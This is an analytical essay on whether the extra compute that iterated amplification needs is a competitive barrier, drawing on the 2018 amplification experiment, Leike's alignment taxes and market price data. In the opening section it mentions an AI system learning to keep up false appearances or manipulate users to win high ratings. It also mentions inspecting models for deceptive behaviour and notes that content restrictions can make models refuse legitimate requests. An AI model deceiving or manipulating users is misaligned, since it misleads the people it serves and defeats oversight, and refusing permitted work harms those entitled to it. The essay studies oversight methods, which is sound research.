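# What spending on inference compute shows about the cost barrier to iterated amplification

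## Iterated amplification and where its extra compute is spent

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. Copies of the current model help a person work out a good answer, and the model then learns to give that answer by itself. Running the copies takes extra computing power, and critics have long objected that competing developers will not pay for it. Yet developers now sell products that use many times the computation needed for a single answer. This leaves open whether the extra cost of amplification is a barrier in itself or only when it brings no commercial return.

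Developers need a way to grade what a machine-learning system does in order to train it. A program can count the score in a game of Go, and people can supply the right labels for photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for tasks it calls "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do such a task, or take in enough of it to judge how well a machine did it. Developers could in principle wait for the outcome, but a new data point on the long-term health of a transit system takes about ten years to arrive. They therefore tend to use a proxy they can measure. The paper gives the example of user-reported satisfaction, which tracks long-term benefit to society well enough until a powerful system optimises for it. The system may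 then learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computation used to run a trained model. Usually a developer pays for training once and for inference every time a customer sends a query. Amplification mixes the two because it runs the model many times to produce the data the model trains on.

### One round of the method

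Christiano and colleagues work through the example of deciding which of two designs for a city's public transit is better. A human overseer splits this into smaller questions about which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. The overseer sends each subquestion to a separate copy of the current model, and each copy answers independently. The overseer then combines the subanswers into a verdict. This requires facts as well as value judgments, for instance about how to compare benefits to different groups of riders and which risks the city should accept.

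In the amplification step, an overseer uses several model calls to answer a question, usually by splitting it into subquestions. In the distillation step, the developer then trains the model to produce the combined answer from the original question in a single run. The training example doesn't include the subquestions, so the model may learn to reach the answer by a quite different route.

The next round then begins with the improved model in the helpers' place. In the transit example, the cost comparison divides into parts such as construction, maintenance and disruption during the works, and maintenance divides further. Nobody has to lay out the full breakdown at once. In each round the overseer makes a single split, and the copies that receive the pieces have already learned, in earlier rounds, to answer questions of that size about as well as a small team once did. The model starts out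 answering at random, so at first the overseer is effectively alone, and the model learns the simple questions that a person can answer without help. The amplified system can then manage slightly harder questions, and the model keeps learning to match a system that improves as it does. If all goes well, the result is a single model that approximates the work of an enormous team of people.

The method closely resembles expert iteration, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero, but its tasks, unlike a game, have no score. The only standard for a good answer is how the overseer splits questions and combines the results.

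All of this assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the result is still a usable training signal, and the copies can work one after another when a task is hard to do in parallel. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement of the research, adds that a person must be able to name the parts of a task and perform its smallest pieces, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Running ten copies for a 10% gain is well worth the cost to a developer who has no other training signal, but not to one who has a cheaper signal, and this is where the objection about cost starts.

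### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tried the scheme on five toy problems with no person involved. A hard-coded algorithm took the overseer's part and split each question by a fixed rule. The five tasks were:

- applying a permutation of 64 items to an item many times over
- evaluating a variable in a chain of 64 assignments
- summing a function over all inputs that match a wildcard pattern
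- finding the distance between two points in a directed graph
- finding the root of the tree that contains a given point

The permutation task shows the mechanism. A permutation σ is a fixed rule that sends each of 64 items to a place among the 64, and the task is to find where item x ends up after k applications, for k between 2 and 63. The decomposer halves the exponent. For example, σ³⁷(x) = σ(σ¹⁸(σ¹⁸(x))), so it queries the model for σ¹⁸(x), queries it again to apply σ¹⁸ to the result, and looks up the last single application. Squares and cubes need only look-ups, so the model learns those first. It then learns the fourth to seventh powers, then the eighth to fifteenth, and so on up to the range from 32 to 63. The full recursion for σ⁶³ ends in 63 separate look-ups, but the trained model gives the answer in one run.

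For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained models by ordinary supervised learning on the true answers. The amplified models had no access to those answers to the full questions, but still solved all five tasks with at most modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. Producing one training target took 3 to 10 calls each to the model and to a second network that had learned to imitate the decomposer. Training then used each target about ten times before discarding it, so generating a target took about as much computation as learning from it, which doubled the total. A parallel worker generated the data, so training took no longer in wall-clock time.

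That factor of two depends heavily on the tenfold reuse of targets. If training had used each target only once, generating the targets would have taken roughly ten times as much compute as learning from them, and the total would have been about eleven times the learning compute. Training was also faster by an order of magnitude because the model processed the background material of a problem (the permutation or the graph) once and reused that work across many questions and subquestions. A task without a large shared context would not get the same speedup.

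Iterated amplification uses extra computation but needs much less expert labour. Supervised learning took tens of millions of labelled examples, while the amplified models took roughly tens of thousands of decomposition examples per task, from 6,000 for the chain of assignments to 24,000 for the shortest path. They needed fewer because splitting a question is easier to learn than answering it. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more examples, but they expect the gap to persist. The method replaces some human effort with computing power, and that trade improves as computing gets cheaper relative to experts.

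"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" lists substantial limits to its experiment. A hand-coded rule replaced the person, so the results don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn splits as messy as theirs. All five problems have an algorithmic solution, whereas the method is meant for problems that have none. The model copied answers, but the paper describes learning a reward function from the amplified system as the expected approach in many important applications. The set of training questions was ready-made; in a realistic case the designer would have to build one that covers every subquestion likely to come up. OpenAI described the idea at the time as being in its "very early stages". On cost, the experiment establishes little more than that the overhead can be small on problems with clean splits and heavy reuse.

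### Three places where the overhead can fall

Overhead here means the extra compute a method needs compared with the most compute-efficient way of reaching the same capability. In iterated amplification, it can arise in generating training targets, in evaluating outputs during reinforcement learning, and in running the amplified system at deployment without distilling it. These overheads can differ by orders of magnitude, so an argument about "the cost of amplification" is hard to assess unless it is clear which one it refers to.

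The 2018 experiment measured the compute used to generate training targets. That compute grows with the number of calls per target and shrinks with the number of times the developer reuses each target. The developer uses it only during training, so the amount doesn't depend on how many customers the model later serves.

Evaluation works differently. In reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at tasks, known as trajectories, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The amplified system now acts as the judge of an attempt and no longer has to write the answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a current form of this idea under the name "amplified oversight": reduce any question that is too hard to supervise directly to questions that people can, by hypothesis, supervise, and train on the resulting judgments. Measured against the cost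 of producing the trajectories, the overhead is a product of two numbers:

overhead = (cost of one evaluation ÷ cost of one trajectory) × (share of trajectories evaluated)

If an amplified evaluation uses 5 times as much compute as a trajectory and the developer applies it to 2% of trajectories, the overhead is 5 × 2% = 10%, a level that advocates of the method have treated as tolerable. Evaluating every trajectory this way would add 500%. An evaluation that uses as much compute as 1,000 trajectories would still add only 10% if the developer ran it on one trajectory in 10,000.

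The other 98% of trajectories still need a score, and the calculation depends on where that score comes from. One option is to give every trajectory a score C that takes little compute, then correct it on the sample. Write A for the amplified judgment and ε for the share of trajectories in the sample. Every trajectory earns C, and a sampled one earns a further (A − C)/ε. The average reward is then C + ε × (A − C)/ε = A, so the model trains, in expectation, on the amplified judgment even though the developer computes it only for the sample. The correction also adds noise, because at ε = 2% it multiplies any gap between C and A by 50. This does little harm where C stays close to A. On the hard tasks for which anyone would want amplification, the two are likely to diverge, and the developer must then either sample more often or build a better low-compute score. The 10% figure is best read as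 applying when a good low-compute score already exists.

The number of model calls becomes large at deployment. Suppose each question splits into 5 subquestions, and the splitting continues for 4 levels below the root. With one model call per question, a single answer takes 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 calls, and the next customer's question takes another 781. A fifth level would raise the count to 3,906 calls per answer.

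Developers already sell three types of inference that go well beyond one short answer. In long reasoning, a single model run writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. In multi-sample inference, a system makes several attempts at the same task and then selects or merges the results. In multi-agent decomposition, a lead agent splits a task and hands the parts to other model instances. All three use their extra compute at deployment, on each request, as an undistilled tree would. Customers' willingness to pay for them is therefore direct evidence about deployment costs, but extending it to the costs of training targets and evaluation requires a further argument.

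### What distillation has to preserve

Distillation is meant to reduce cost by removing the need to run the tree in deployment. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, describe the familiar goal of distillation in general as a compact student that approaches its teacher's competence and costs less to run.

Suppose a developer uses four rounds of training to replace the tree of 781 calls. In each round, the developer makes a million targets and trains the model on them. Each target uses a single split, which takes 6 calls (one for the question and five for its parts), so the targets for all four rounds take 24 million calls. If the training loses nothing along the way, the model can then do in one call what the whole tree did. The undistilled tree uses 780 extra calls on every customer question, so its extra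 calls would exceed 24 million after about 31,000 questions. This comparison leaves out the computation for the training updates themselves, but a widely used model would still pass any plausible break-even point quickly, because the developer trains it once and would otherwise have to run the tree for every question.

At least one company, Deep Cogito, has advertised this route by name. Its *Cogito v2 Preview* (July 2025) introduced four openly licensed models and credited a procedure called Iterated Distillation and Amplification. The company says its models internalise the reasoning process instead of simply searching longer at inference time.

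The saving is only useful if the single run is nearly as good as the team. In Christiano and colleagues' experiment, the trained model was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. Errors in subanswers also led to errors in the amplified system's answers. At each depth of the permutation problem, it did slightly worse than the model did one level below, because it needed several correct subanswers to get one answer right.

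Recent work with language models points the same way. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model debate each problem and criticise one another's reasoning, then trained single, smaller models on the results. They wanted to avoid the computation of running a group, which can grow with the square of the number of agents when the group is densely connected. The distilled models improved on ordinary single models by 4.8% overall and fell slightly short of the full debate. Gains averaged 4–6% on the kinds of problem the models had trained on and 1–3% on others, and there was a limit to how much small models could learn. This is an easier case than amplification because the agents debated freely, with no overseer splitting the question, and because the developers kept only reasoning that ended in an answer they already knew to be correct, which they could not do for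 a task beyond human scale.

How much a distilled system loses can also depend on the metric. In *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) condensed multi-agent workflows for data science into a skill that one agent could use. Keeping the original workflow's guidance on how to proceed raised the agent's score by 19.6 points when they graded the choice of method, but lowered it by 10.3 points when they graded numerical error on the same problems. A developer could easily judge distillation a success on one of these measures and ship a product that does poorly on the other.

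If distillation does lose capability, the developer can ship the weaker model and risk losing customers to a rival, or keep part of the tree at deployment and use more compute on every request. One level of splitting takes 6 calls per request, and two levels take 31. This extra compute is a kind of "performance tax", the percentage of extra inference compute an aligned model needs to match a less aligned one. Lost capability also hurts training, because the distilled model supplies the helpers for the next round. A round makes progress only if amplification adds more capability than distillation loses. When a team is just 10% better than a single copy, even a small loss in distillation can cancel the gain.

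### Competitiveness in training and in performance

How much overhead a developer can accept depends on its rivals. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) found the usual talk of "competitiveness" unclear and split it into two criteria. A proposal is training competitive if a team, or a group of teams, with a reasonable lead could carry out the training procedure without losing that lead entirely. It is performance competitive if the finished system could do what people want advanced AI to do, including filling the economic niches they want it to fill.

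The criteria match fairly well with where the overhead falls. The costs of generating targets and evaluating outputs count against training competitiveness. Needing 781 calls per answer would count against performance competitiveness, because a rival's one-call model could fill niches that the tree is too slow and expensive to enter. This last point extends Hubinger's criterion, since his own discussion of amplification's performance covers what the system could do but doesn't estimate the cost of running it.

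His verdict on imitative amplification, the version in which the model simply learns to imitate the amplified system, is conditionally favourable. He thought that training by imitating human language, combined with techniques for learning from fewer examples, would probably be competitive for highly cognitive work such as general-purpose decision-making, but not for fine motor control. If the main economic uses of advanced AI are cognitive, the method should be competitive enough. He adds that training can be competitive only if the model substantially compresses what the amplified system does, which is the same demand on distillation as before. In the variant he assesses, the amplified system also repeatedly inspects the model for deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour. If training does not naturally produce models transparent enough to pass this inspection, the procedure could stall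 there, however cheap compute becomes.

Whether imitative amplification is competitive in performance depends on the ideal end point of the process, which Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is a massive tree of people consulting one another to answer a question. Imitative amplification should be competitive if a suitably trained person can always break a task that is too hard into easier ones, but not if the hardest problems need flashes of insight that no tree of people can reproduce. Five years later, *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) questioned whether people can do this, because decomposition by people is hard to scale to complex tasks. It considered models more promising, and cited evidence that developers can train reasoning models to split tasks into parts that a human-level AI can solve.

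Hubinger gave no compute figures for either criterion, so his verdict doesn't show how much overhead is too much. A team with a lead of several months could probably accept a 10% compute overhead on its reinforcement learning. Doubling the compute for its largest training run would be a much harder decision, and would depend on what else the team could have done with the same machines.

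## The case that extra cost is a real barrier

Jan Leike, who led the safety team at OpenAI, thought that in a competitive market a developer might be unable to afford even a 10% overhead. He gave his reasons in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from the time when OpenAI's current models were ChatGPT and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. An alignment tax is any additional cost of aligning an AI system, and Leike separates three:

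- a performance tax, when the aligned model does worse at something than an unaligned one would
- a development tax, the researcher time, computation and payments for human feedback that go into aligning the model
- a time-to-deployment tax, the delay between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned well enough to release

These costs grow in different ways. Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, and thought most of that work would have cost about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The delay had fallen from nine months for GPT-3 to about three, because OpenAI could reuse data and code. He didn't expect the same steps to work for much more capable models, which would need AI-assisted evaluation for tasks that people struggle to judge. The infrastructure to do this well was still being developed. A performance tax, by contrast,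 recurs with every request.

### Measuring the performance tax in compute

Researchers had usually measured the performance tax by how far benchmark scores fell after alignment training. Leike prefers to measure the extra inference compute needed to make up for the loss, because this translates more directly into money. His examples use best-of-n sampling, in which a model produces n answers and the system keeps the best. An aligned model that always needs best-of-2 to match an unaligned model uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100%.

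Leike overstates the tax in his other example, where a developer runs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks. He multiplies 4 by 10% to get 40%, but those tasks would have taken one run each anyway. Total compute is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times what it was, so the tax is 30%.

Running best-of-n on a share f of tasks increases compute by a fraction f × (n − 1). A developer who wants to limit the increase to 10% can run best-of-2 on one task in ten, or best-of-11 on one task in a hundred. The same limit would allow an undistilled tree of 781 calls on only about one task in 7,800. These figures exclude the work of picking the best answer, which could be considerable where answers are hard to judge.

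Alignment training can also improve a product. Leike reports that human evaluators preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, which is a large negative alignment tax. His worry about competition applies to methods that make the product worse or more expensive for the customer.

### Whether a 10% difference loses the customer

Leike considers several companies whose pretrained models are about equally capable. If one trains a more aligned model that is worse at some task, customers who care about that task have a reason to switch. Switching takes little work for customers who use the model through an API (a programming interface), so being 10% more expensive could lose a company many customers in the long run. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative safety measures than Stable Diffusion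 and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he notes that the products also differed in other ways. Even a company with no rivals has a reason to avoid the alignment tax, since customers pay less for a weaker model and every day of delay loses sales.

Economists have since measured how buyers respond to prices, and the response looks milder than this. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from Microsoft Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many models. Their preliminary short-run price elasticities are just above one, so a 10% price rise would reduce use by slightly more than 10%. Lisk (2026) estimated an elasticity of about 0.78 on OpenRouter, or 1.10 under a different assumption about the size of the market, so the same price rise would reduce use by about 8% or 11%.

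Buyers also accept much larger differences in price. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models were 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Yet Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models kept an average of 80% of monthly usage on OpenRouter at about six times the price of open ones. If a 10% difference were enough to lose the market, closed models could hardly have kept that share. A 10% increase in inference compute also raises the price by less than 10% when compute is only part of what the customer pays for. If compute makes up half the price, the price rises by 5%.

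This evidence doesn't settle Leike's claim, which was about the long run. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter accounts for just under 1% of the total market for running language models. Lisk estimated demand for groups of models, but two nearly identical models from rival companies probably compete much more closely than open models do with closed ones. The evidence on how freely customers switch models also conflicts. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once, which fits Leike's view of switching costs, while Demirer and colleagues found that most firms concentrate their use on one model. They also found frequent turnover among the leading models, so a customer who stays with one model this month may well have left it within a year. A developer with a 10% overhead would probably lose some sales but stay in business. We can infer little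 from these estimates about a developer whose costs are double or ten times those of a rival.

### The 10% target for iterated amplification

The same 10% figure appears in an earlier discussion of amplification. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or operate, and date-competitive if developers can create it not much later than the alternatives.

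Which of these matters most depends on how AI develops, and Kokotajlo sketched three scenarios. In one, a single AI system improves so rapidly that its owner gains a decisive advantage. A project that finishes 100 days late then loses, even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. In another, AI agents take over more and more of the economy across several decades, and the designs with the best combination of cost and performance spread. In the last, a few powerful factions manoeuvre against each other for almost a decade, and each needs the most capable AI advisers it can get at almost any price.

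Kokotajlo rated iterated amplification as decently date-competitive but less competitive on cost and performance, though he called his ratings "mere hot takes". In the discussion under *Three Kinds of Competitiveness*, a commenter replied that the method aims to be competitive on both cost and performance, with an overhead of about 10% at most. The commenter is almost certainly Christiano, because another participant attributes to "Paul" a view argued in the same thread, that cost and performance belong in a single measure. He added that the goal might not be possible, because it depended on keeping the share and cost of amplified evaluations low. When Kokotajlo said he was glad to have been wrong about the cost, the reply was that the best existing implementation would be neither competitive nor scalably aligned. In 2020 the 10% overhead was a research target, and nobody in the discussion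 claimed the method had reached it.

Leike was writing about inference compute, while the mechanism in Christiano's reply uses the extra compute in training. So although a method that met the target would seem to be right at the limit Leike feared, his argument applies in full only if distillation loses capability. If distillation loses nothing, the performance tax is zero and the 10% becomes a development tax, which the developer can spread over every customer.

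Christiano and Kokotajlo also disagreed in the thread about whether one percentage can describe competitiveness. Christiano argued that a developer can usually trade performance for cost continuously, so it makes sense to ask whether a system is "competitive with X% overhead". Kokotajlo replied that the rate of exchange depends on the contest. Doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in the slow economic scenario, or to a hundredth in the struggle between factions. In that struggle, a small loss of capability would matter far more than a large difference in price, so an aligned system would need to match its rivals' performance at almost any cost.

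### Why a larger budget does not remove the disadvantage

Both discussions took place before developers sold long reasoning and teams of agents. A company that now uses fifteen times the compute of a single answer may still mind another 10%, because its rivals can sell the same kind of product without that addition. If fifteen times the compute is the cheapest way to reach some level of performance, the overhead is only what the aligned system needs beyond that.

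Suppose that performance P rises with the logarithm of inference compute C:

P(C) = a + b × log₁₀(C)

Here b is the number of points a system gains from each tenfold increase in compute. This is roughly the pattern in the charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1 in 2024. Now suppose an aligned system needs k times as much compute as its rival for the same result. With a budget of C, it does only as well as the rival would with C/k:

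a + b × log₁₀(C/k) = P(C) − b × log₁₀(k)

The rival's lead is b × log₁₀(k), which doesn't depend on C. If both companies increase their inference budgets a hundredfold, both systems improve by 2b points and the lead stays the same. High spending on inference therefore shows that developers will pay for more performance, but it doesn't reduce the disadvantage from a given overhead ratio.

A rule of thumb in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, can be used to estimate the size of the lead. Ord treats a tenfold increase in inference compute as equivalent to roughly a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pre-training compute, so a tenfold overhead is like having about a fifth of the pre-training compute. He cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute used to pre-train language models grew about fivefold a year from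 2020 to 2024. At that rate, a tenfold overhead puts a developer about one year behind.

| Overhead factor k | Rival's lead | Lead if b is 10 points | Equivalent delay (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.04b | 0.4 points | 2 weeks |
| 2 | 0.30b | 3.0 points | 3.6 months |
| 10 | 1.00b | 10 points | 12 months |
| 15 | 1.18b | 11.8 points | 14 months |

These delays are only illustrative. In the research behind Ord's rule, the exchange rate ranges from 0.5 to 1, so a tenfold overhead could mean a delay of 9 to 17 months rather than a year. Ord also thought the growth of pre-training had slowed by early 2025, which would lengthen the delay because a developer would need more time to make up the same ratio. If pre-training compute only doubled each year, a tenfold overhead would mean a delay of about 28 months.

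The exchange rate between training and inference compute also varies by task. In *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), one of Ord's sources, Villalobos and Atkinson expected that on most language tasks, 1–2 extra orders of magnitude of inference compute could save about one order of magnitude of training compute. For tasks that divide into easier subtasks, they expected that 2–3 extra orders could save about two. Amplification is meant for tasks of this kind, so its extra calls may achieve more than extra calls do in general. All of these estimates predate models trained to reason at length.

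The table puts 10% and a factor of 15 on the same scale, but it is less reliable at the high end. Christiano recommended comparing technologies in steps of 10%, because usually no one has tried spending 1,000 times more on something in a sensible way. A doubling is about 7 such steps, and a factor of 15 is about 28. The lead of 0.04b at k = 1.1 requires the logarithmic curve to hold only near the present budget, while the lead of 1.18b at k = 15 requires it to hold over more than an order of magnitude.

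The argument also assumes that the overhead grows in proportion to the budget. If alignment instead takes a fixed amount F out of a budget C, the rival's lead is b × log₁₀(C/(C − F)), which shrinks as the budget grows. With F at 10 units, the lead is 0.30b on a budget of 20 units, 0.02b on 200 and 0.002b on 2,000. According to Leike, the work that went into InstructGPT was largely a fixed cost of this type. Amplification's overhead mostly grows with use, because an undistilled tree adds calls to every request, and a developer that trains on ten times as many trajectories must also run ten times as many evaluations unless it can sample a smaller share of them.

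### Where the argument is weaker

Returns to inference compute aren't always logarithmic. Villalobos and Atkinson tested game-playing agents on the board game Hex and found an S-shaped curve, with little gain from extra compute at either end. Ord reports that many ways of using more inference reach a plateau, where more compute can't raise performance without further research. On a plateau the two systems can score the same, as long as the aligned developer has k times the compute at which the curve flattens. The rival still needs only 1/k of that compute and can use the difference to serve more customers or train a better model. Plateaus also move, as when OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

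Many buyers need only a certain standard of work. If both systems can check an invoice correctly, the customer has no use for the rival's better performance, and the overhead matters only as a difference in price, which can be trivial. For example, a task might be worth $50 to the buyer and take 50 cents of compute on the rival's model and a dollar on the aligned one. The aligned system costs twice as much, but the difference is 1% of the task's value. As compute gets cheaper, the ratio stays at two while the difference falls to 5 cents and then to half a cent. This is probably the best reply to the relative argument, because the absolute cost of alignment for a fixed task falls towards zero. The reply works less well for a firm that buys ten million such tasks, and hardly at all at the frontier, where customers pay for work that no model could do the year before.

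A developer with a lead can use some of it to offset the overhead of alignment. On the assumptions behind the table, a six-month lead offsets an overhead of about 3.2 times, and a three-month lead about 1.8 times. Hubinger's criterion of training competitiveness also allows for using a lead this way. If k stays constant, the developer loses those months once and then keeps pace. If harder tasks need deeper trees, k grows and the lead keeps shrinking. In Kokotajlo's scenario of sudden takeoff, where 100 days decide the outcome, the same assumptions allow an overhead of about 1.9 times. He thought cost would be only a minor problem there because the first project to get close could attract a lot of investment, for example through nationalisation, and use it to pay for amplification.

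That answer assumes money can buy more chips. When chips are scarce and a developer's machines are fully booked, any extra computation displaces work that customers would have paid for. Ord points out that if developers use a hundred times as much inference per task, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks. By the same reasoning, the chips can serve 91% of the original requests if each needs 10% more computation, half if each needs twice as much, and fewer than 7% if each needs 15 times as much. Scarcity also makes each extra hour of computation more expensive. Suppose an hour on a chip costs a developer $2 and earns $5 from customers. Using another hour for alignment costs at most $2 when machines are idle, but $5 in lost sales when they are fully booked.

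How much an overhead at deployment adds to the total depends on how heavily people use the model. Ord approximates the compute a system uses over its lifetime, leaving out constant factors, as

total = (N × D) + post-training + (d × N × I)

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), d the number of requests and I the number of tokens per answer. For a model of about GPT-4's size he suggests a trillion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Running the model then uses as much compute as pre-training it after about 10 billion requests. Leaving post-training aside, at 100 million requests a tenfold overhead on every answer would raise the lifetime total by only 9%. At a trillion requests it would multiply the total almost tenfold. Kokotajlo had expected operating costs to matter much less than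 the cost of creating a system, at least for the question of who controls the future. But according to Ord, commercial frontier systems usually use more compute in deployment than in training.

The competitive disadvantage disappears if every developer has to bear the same overhead. Leike says that companies in a highly competitive market can't afford significant alignment taxes unless someone enforces universal alignment standards. A rule requiring all of them to use amplified supervision would set k at 1 for each company relative to the others, however much compute it took. Prices would be higher or capabilities lower for everyone, but no company would fall behind the others as a result. Such a rule would be difficult to enforce across companies and countries, and more so as the overhead grows, because companies would gain more by cheating.

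### Leike's exception for alignment research

Leike himself thought a performance tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable when AI systems do alignment research. The research isn't for sale, and he thinks researchers should share it freely, so competitors can't win customers by doing it with less compute. Whether the tax is acceptable depends instead on how large the job is compared with the developer's other spending.

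In his main example, each new generation of models needs a fixed amount of alignment work, which would cost 1% of the development budget without any tax. A tax of 1,000% adds ten times that amount, bringing the total to 11%. A tax of 10,000% would bring it to 101%, so the larger figure in his range is affordable only if the untaxed work costs well under 1%. He adds that the tax must not rise much from one generation to the next, or the taxes will compound. Alternatively, researchers might need to find a solution only once, if it kept working however capable models became. The size of the tax would then hardly matter, as long as humanity could raise the total in time.

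The exception covers iterated amplification when developers use it to supervise automated researchers, where an overhead too high for a commercial product might be tolerable. Developers would have to choose to pay for it, since no customer will. Even an affordable performance tax can cause delays, because on a fixed number of chips, research that takes ten times the compute takes up to ten times as long. Leike warns that if alignment research can't keep up with capabilities, the world would have to slow or pause AI progress, which would be very hard to coordinate.

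## The case that the missing payoff, not the cost, is the barrier

The opposite view starts from what developers and customers already pay for. Several writers supply parts of it, and put together the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers and customers accept large multiples of inference compute when the results improve.
2. The overhead planned for amplification is no larger than those multiples.
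3. So the cost of compute alone cannot explain a refusal to use amplification.
4. The explanation must therefore be that the extra compute buys nothing customers value.

The argument starts from the claim that people pay for large multiples of inference compute, which is mostly an observation. It then assumes that amplification would need no larger a multiple, though nobody has shown that amplification works at scale. It infers that amplification is affordable, on the assumption that people who can bear a large expense for one purpose can bear a smaller one for another. Finally, it concludes by elimination that the missing payoff is the barrier, which fails if people have some other reason to refuse.

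### What the premises rest on

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that its agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The company, which sells the more expensive product, adds that a multi-agent system is economically viable only when the task is valuable enough to pay for the better performance. Epoch AI gives one reason why customers might meet this condition. Harder tasks often inherently need more steps, so a customer who pays for a long run may be buying work that no short run could do.

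Spending is also an imperfect measure of what customers get. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues show in *Test-Time Compute Games* that companies selling access to models have a financial incentive to use more inference compute even when it adds little to answer quality, because they charge for the compute. They propose an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality, and the user pays according to how much more value the winner offers than the runner-up. Payments in such an auction would be better evidence of value than today's bills.

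The claim about amplification's overhead depends on which overhead we mean. The 10% target and the doubling in the 2018 experiment are both far below a factor of 15, but an undistilled tree of 781 calls is far above it.

A larger budget doesn't cancel the advantage of a rival that leaves out the overhead, and a defender of the payoff view can accept this. The overhead adds no capability, so any payoff must come from some other benefit. That could be an answer the customer can check or a lower risk of a costly failure. Whether a rival gains by leaving out the overhead depends on whether anyone will pay for such benefits.

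### Paying for one good and paying for another

Suppose a single answer costs $1 in compute, a research report by a team of agents costs $15, and the developer charges customers exactly what the compute costs. A customer who buys the report must value it at least $14 more than the single answer. Now suppose amplified supervision raises the report's price by 10%, to $16.50. If the report reads the same as before, the customer has no reason to pay the extra $1.50, even though they would pay $14 more for a report than for a single answer.

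In general, a customer pays for k times the compute when the improvement is worth more than (k − 1) × c, where c is the cost of one answer. They will pay a further overhead h only if it adds value of more than h × k × c. A purchase of the report is evidence of the value of the improvement, but not of the supervision. A customer who would have paid $40 can afford $16.50, but will still choose a rival's identical report at $15.

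Better supervision also benefits people who don't pay for it. If it makes a dangerous failure somewhere in the world less likely, each customer gets only a tiny part of the benefit, whether or not they buy. So even a customer who cares a great deal about AI safety could reasonably decline to pay for it.

Amplification is also meant for tasks where people can't judge the answer unaided, so customers will often be unable to tell a well-supervised answer from a plausible one. Their preferences are therefore least informative on the tasks where the method is supposed to help. They might pay an auditor to check the answer, or learn from later failures, though for a transit system learning that way could take a decade.

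The post *The Sweet Lesson* argues that solutions to AI safety should scale with compute. Its examples include running a longer debate between AI assistants to become more confident that training encourages honesty. A commenter remarked that debate and iterated amplification often do turn more compute into better results, but that their designers leave this aim implicit. Developers publish charts of how test scores rise with compute, which customers can use to decide whether the next tenfold increase is worth buying. To sell supervision in the same way, a developer would need a comparable chart for safety.

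Inference compute can sometimes make a model both more useful and safer. *The Sweet Lesson* cites deliberative alignment, which has a model reason about written principles so that more inference compute makes it safer. Where customers already pay for the model's reasoning, using part of it for safety may add very little cost.

### Alignment windfalls

James Brady, head of engineering at Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, uses the term "alignment windfall" for an investment that a company expects both to help align transformative AI and to make money on net over the next 3–12 months. He calls an investment an "alignment tax" if the company expects it to help with alignment but lose money over the same period.

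A measure that costs $10 million and brings in $4 million a year for five years returns twice its cost, but it counts as a tax under the time limit because it is still $6 million down after the first year. A company with patient investors might adopt it anyway. Brady thinks startups mostly wouldn't, because they work in short cycles and tend to make many local decisions rather than follow a grand strategy.

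Brady's examples of windfalls include reinforcement learning from human feedback, tools for understanding what happens inside a model, and factored cognition. Factored cognition means splitting a problem into small parts that people can supervise, as the overseer does in amplification. Brady thinks it could extend to much knowledge work where tasks are fuzzy or open-ended, or where feedback is slow. Amplification is meant for similar tasks, so if he is right, it could bring a return on the work its supporters most want to use it for. He is not a neutral judge, because Elicit builds its product this way.

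The case of instruction training has better evidence. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike describes a performance tax on usability that was "quite significantly negative" for most uses, because a pretrained model isn't trying to help and is hard to direct. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. Leike guessed that they probably still would if OpenAI spent a lot of inference compute on the base models, but only the preference itself was observed. If a base model needed ten times the compute to please customers as much, the aligned model would need 90% less, and the tax would be −90%. He also warns that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests.

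InstructGPT's alignment training had commercial value because following instructions was both the alignment goal and what customers wanted, and customers could see the difference within a few minutes of use. Amplification's benefit is harder to see, so InstructGPT is evidence that an alignment method can have commercial value, but not that amplification would.

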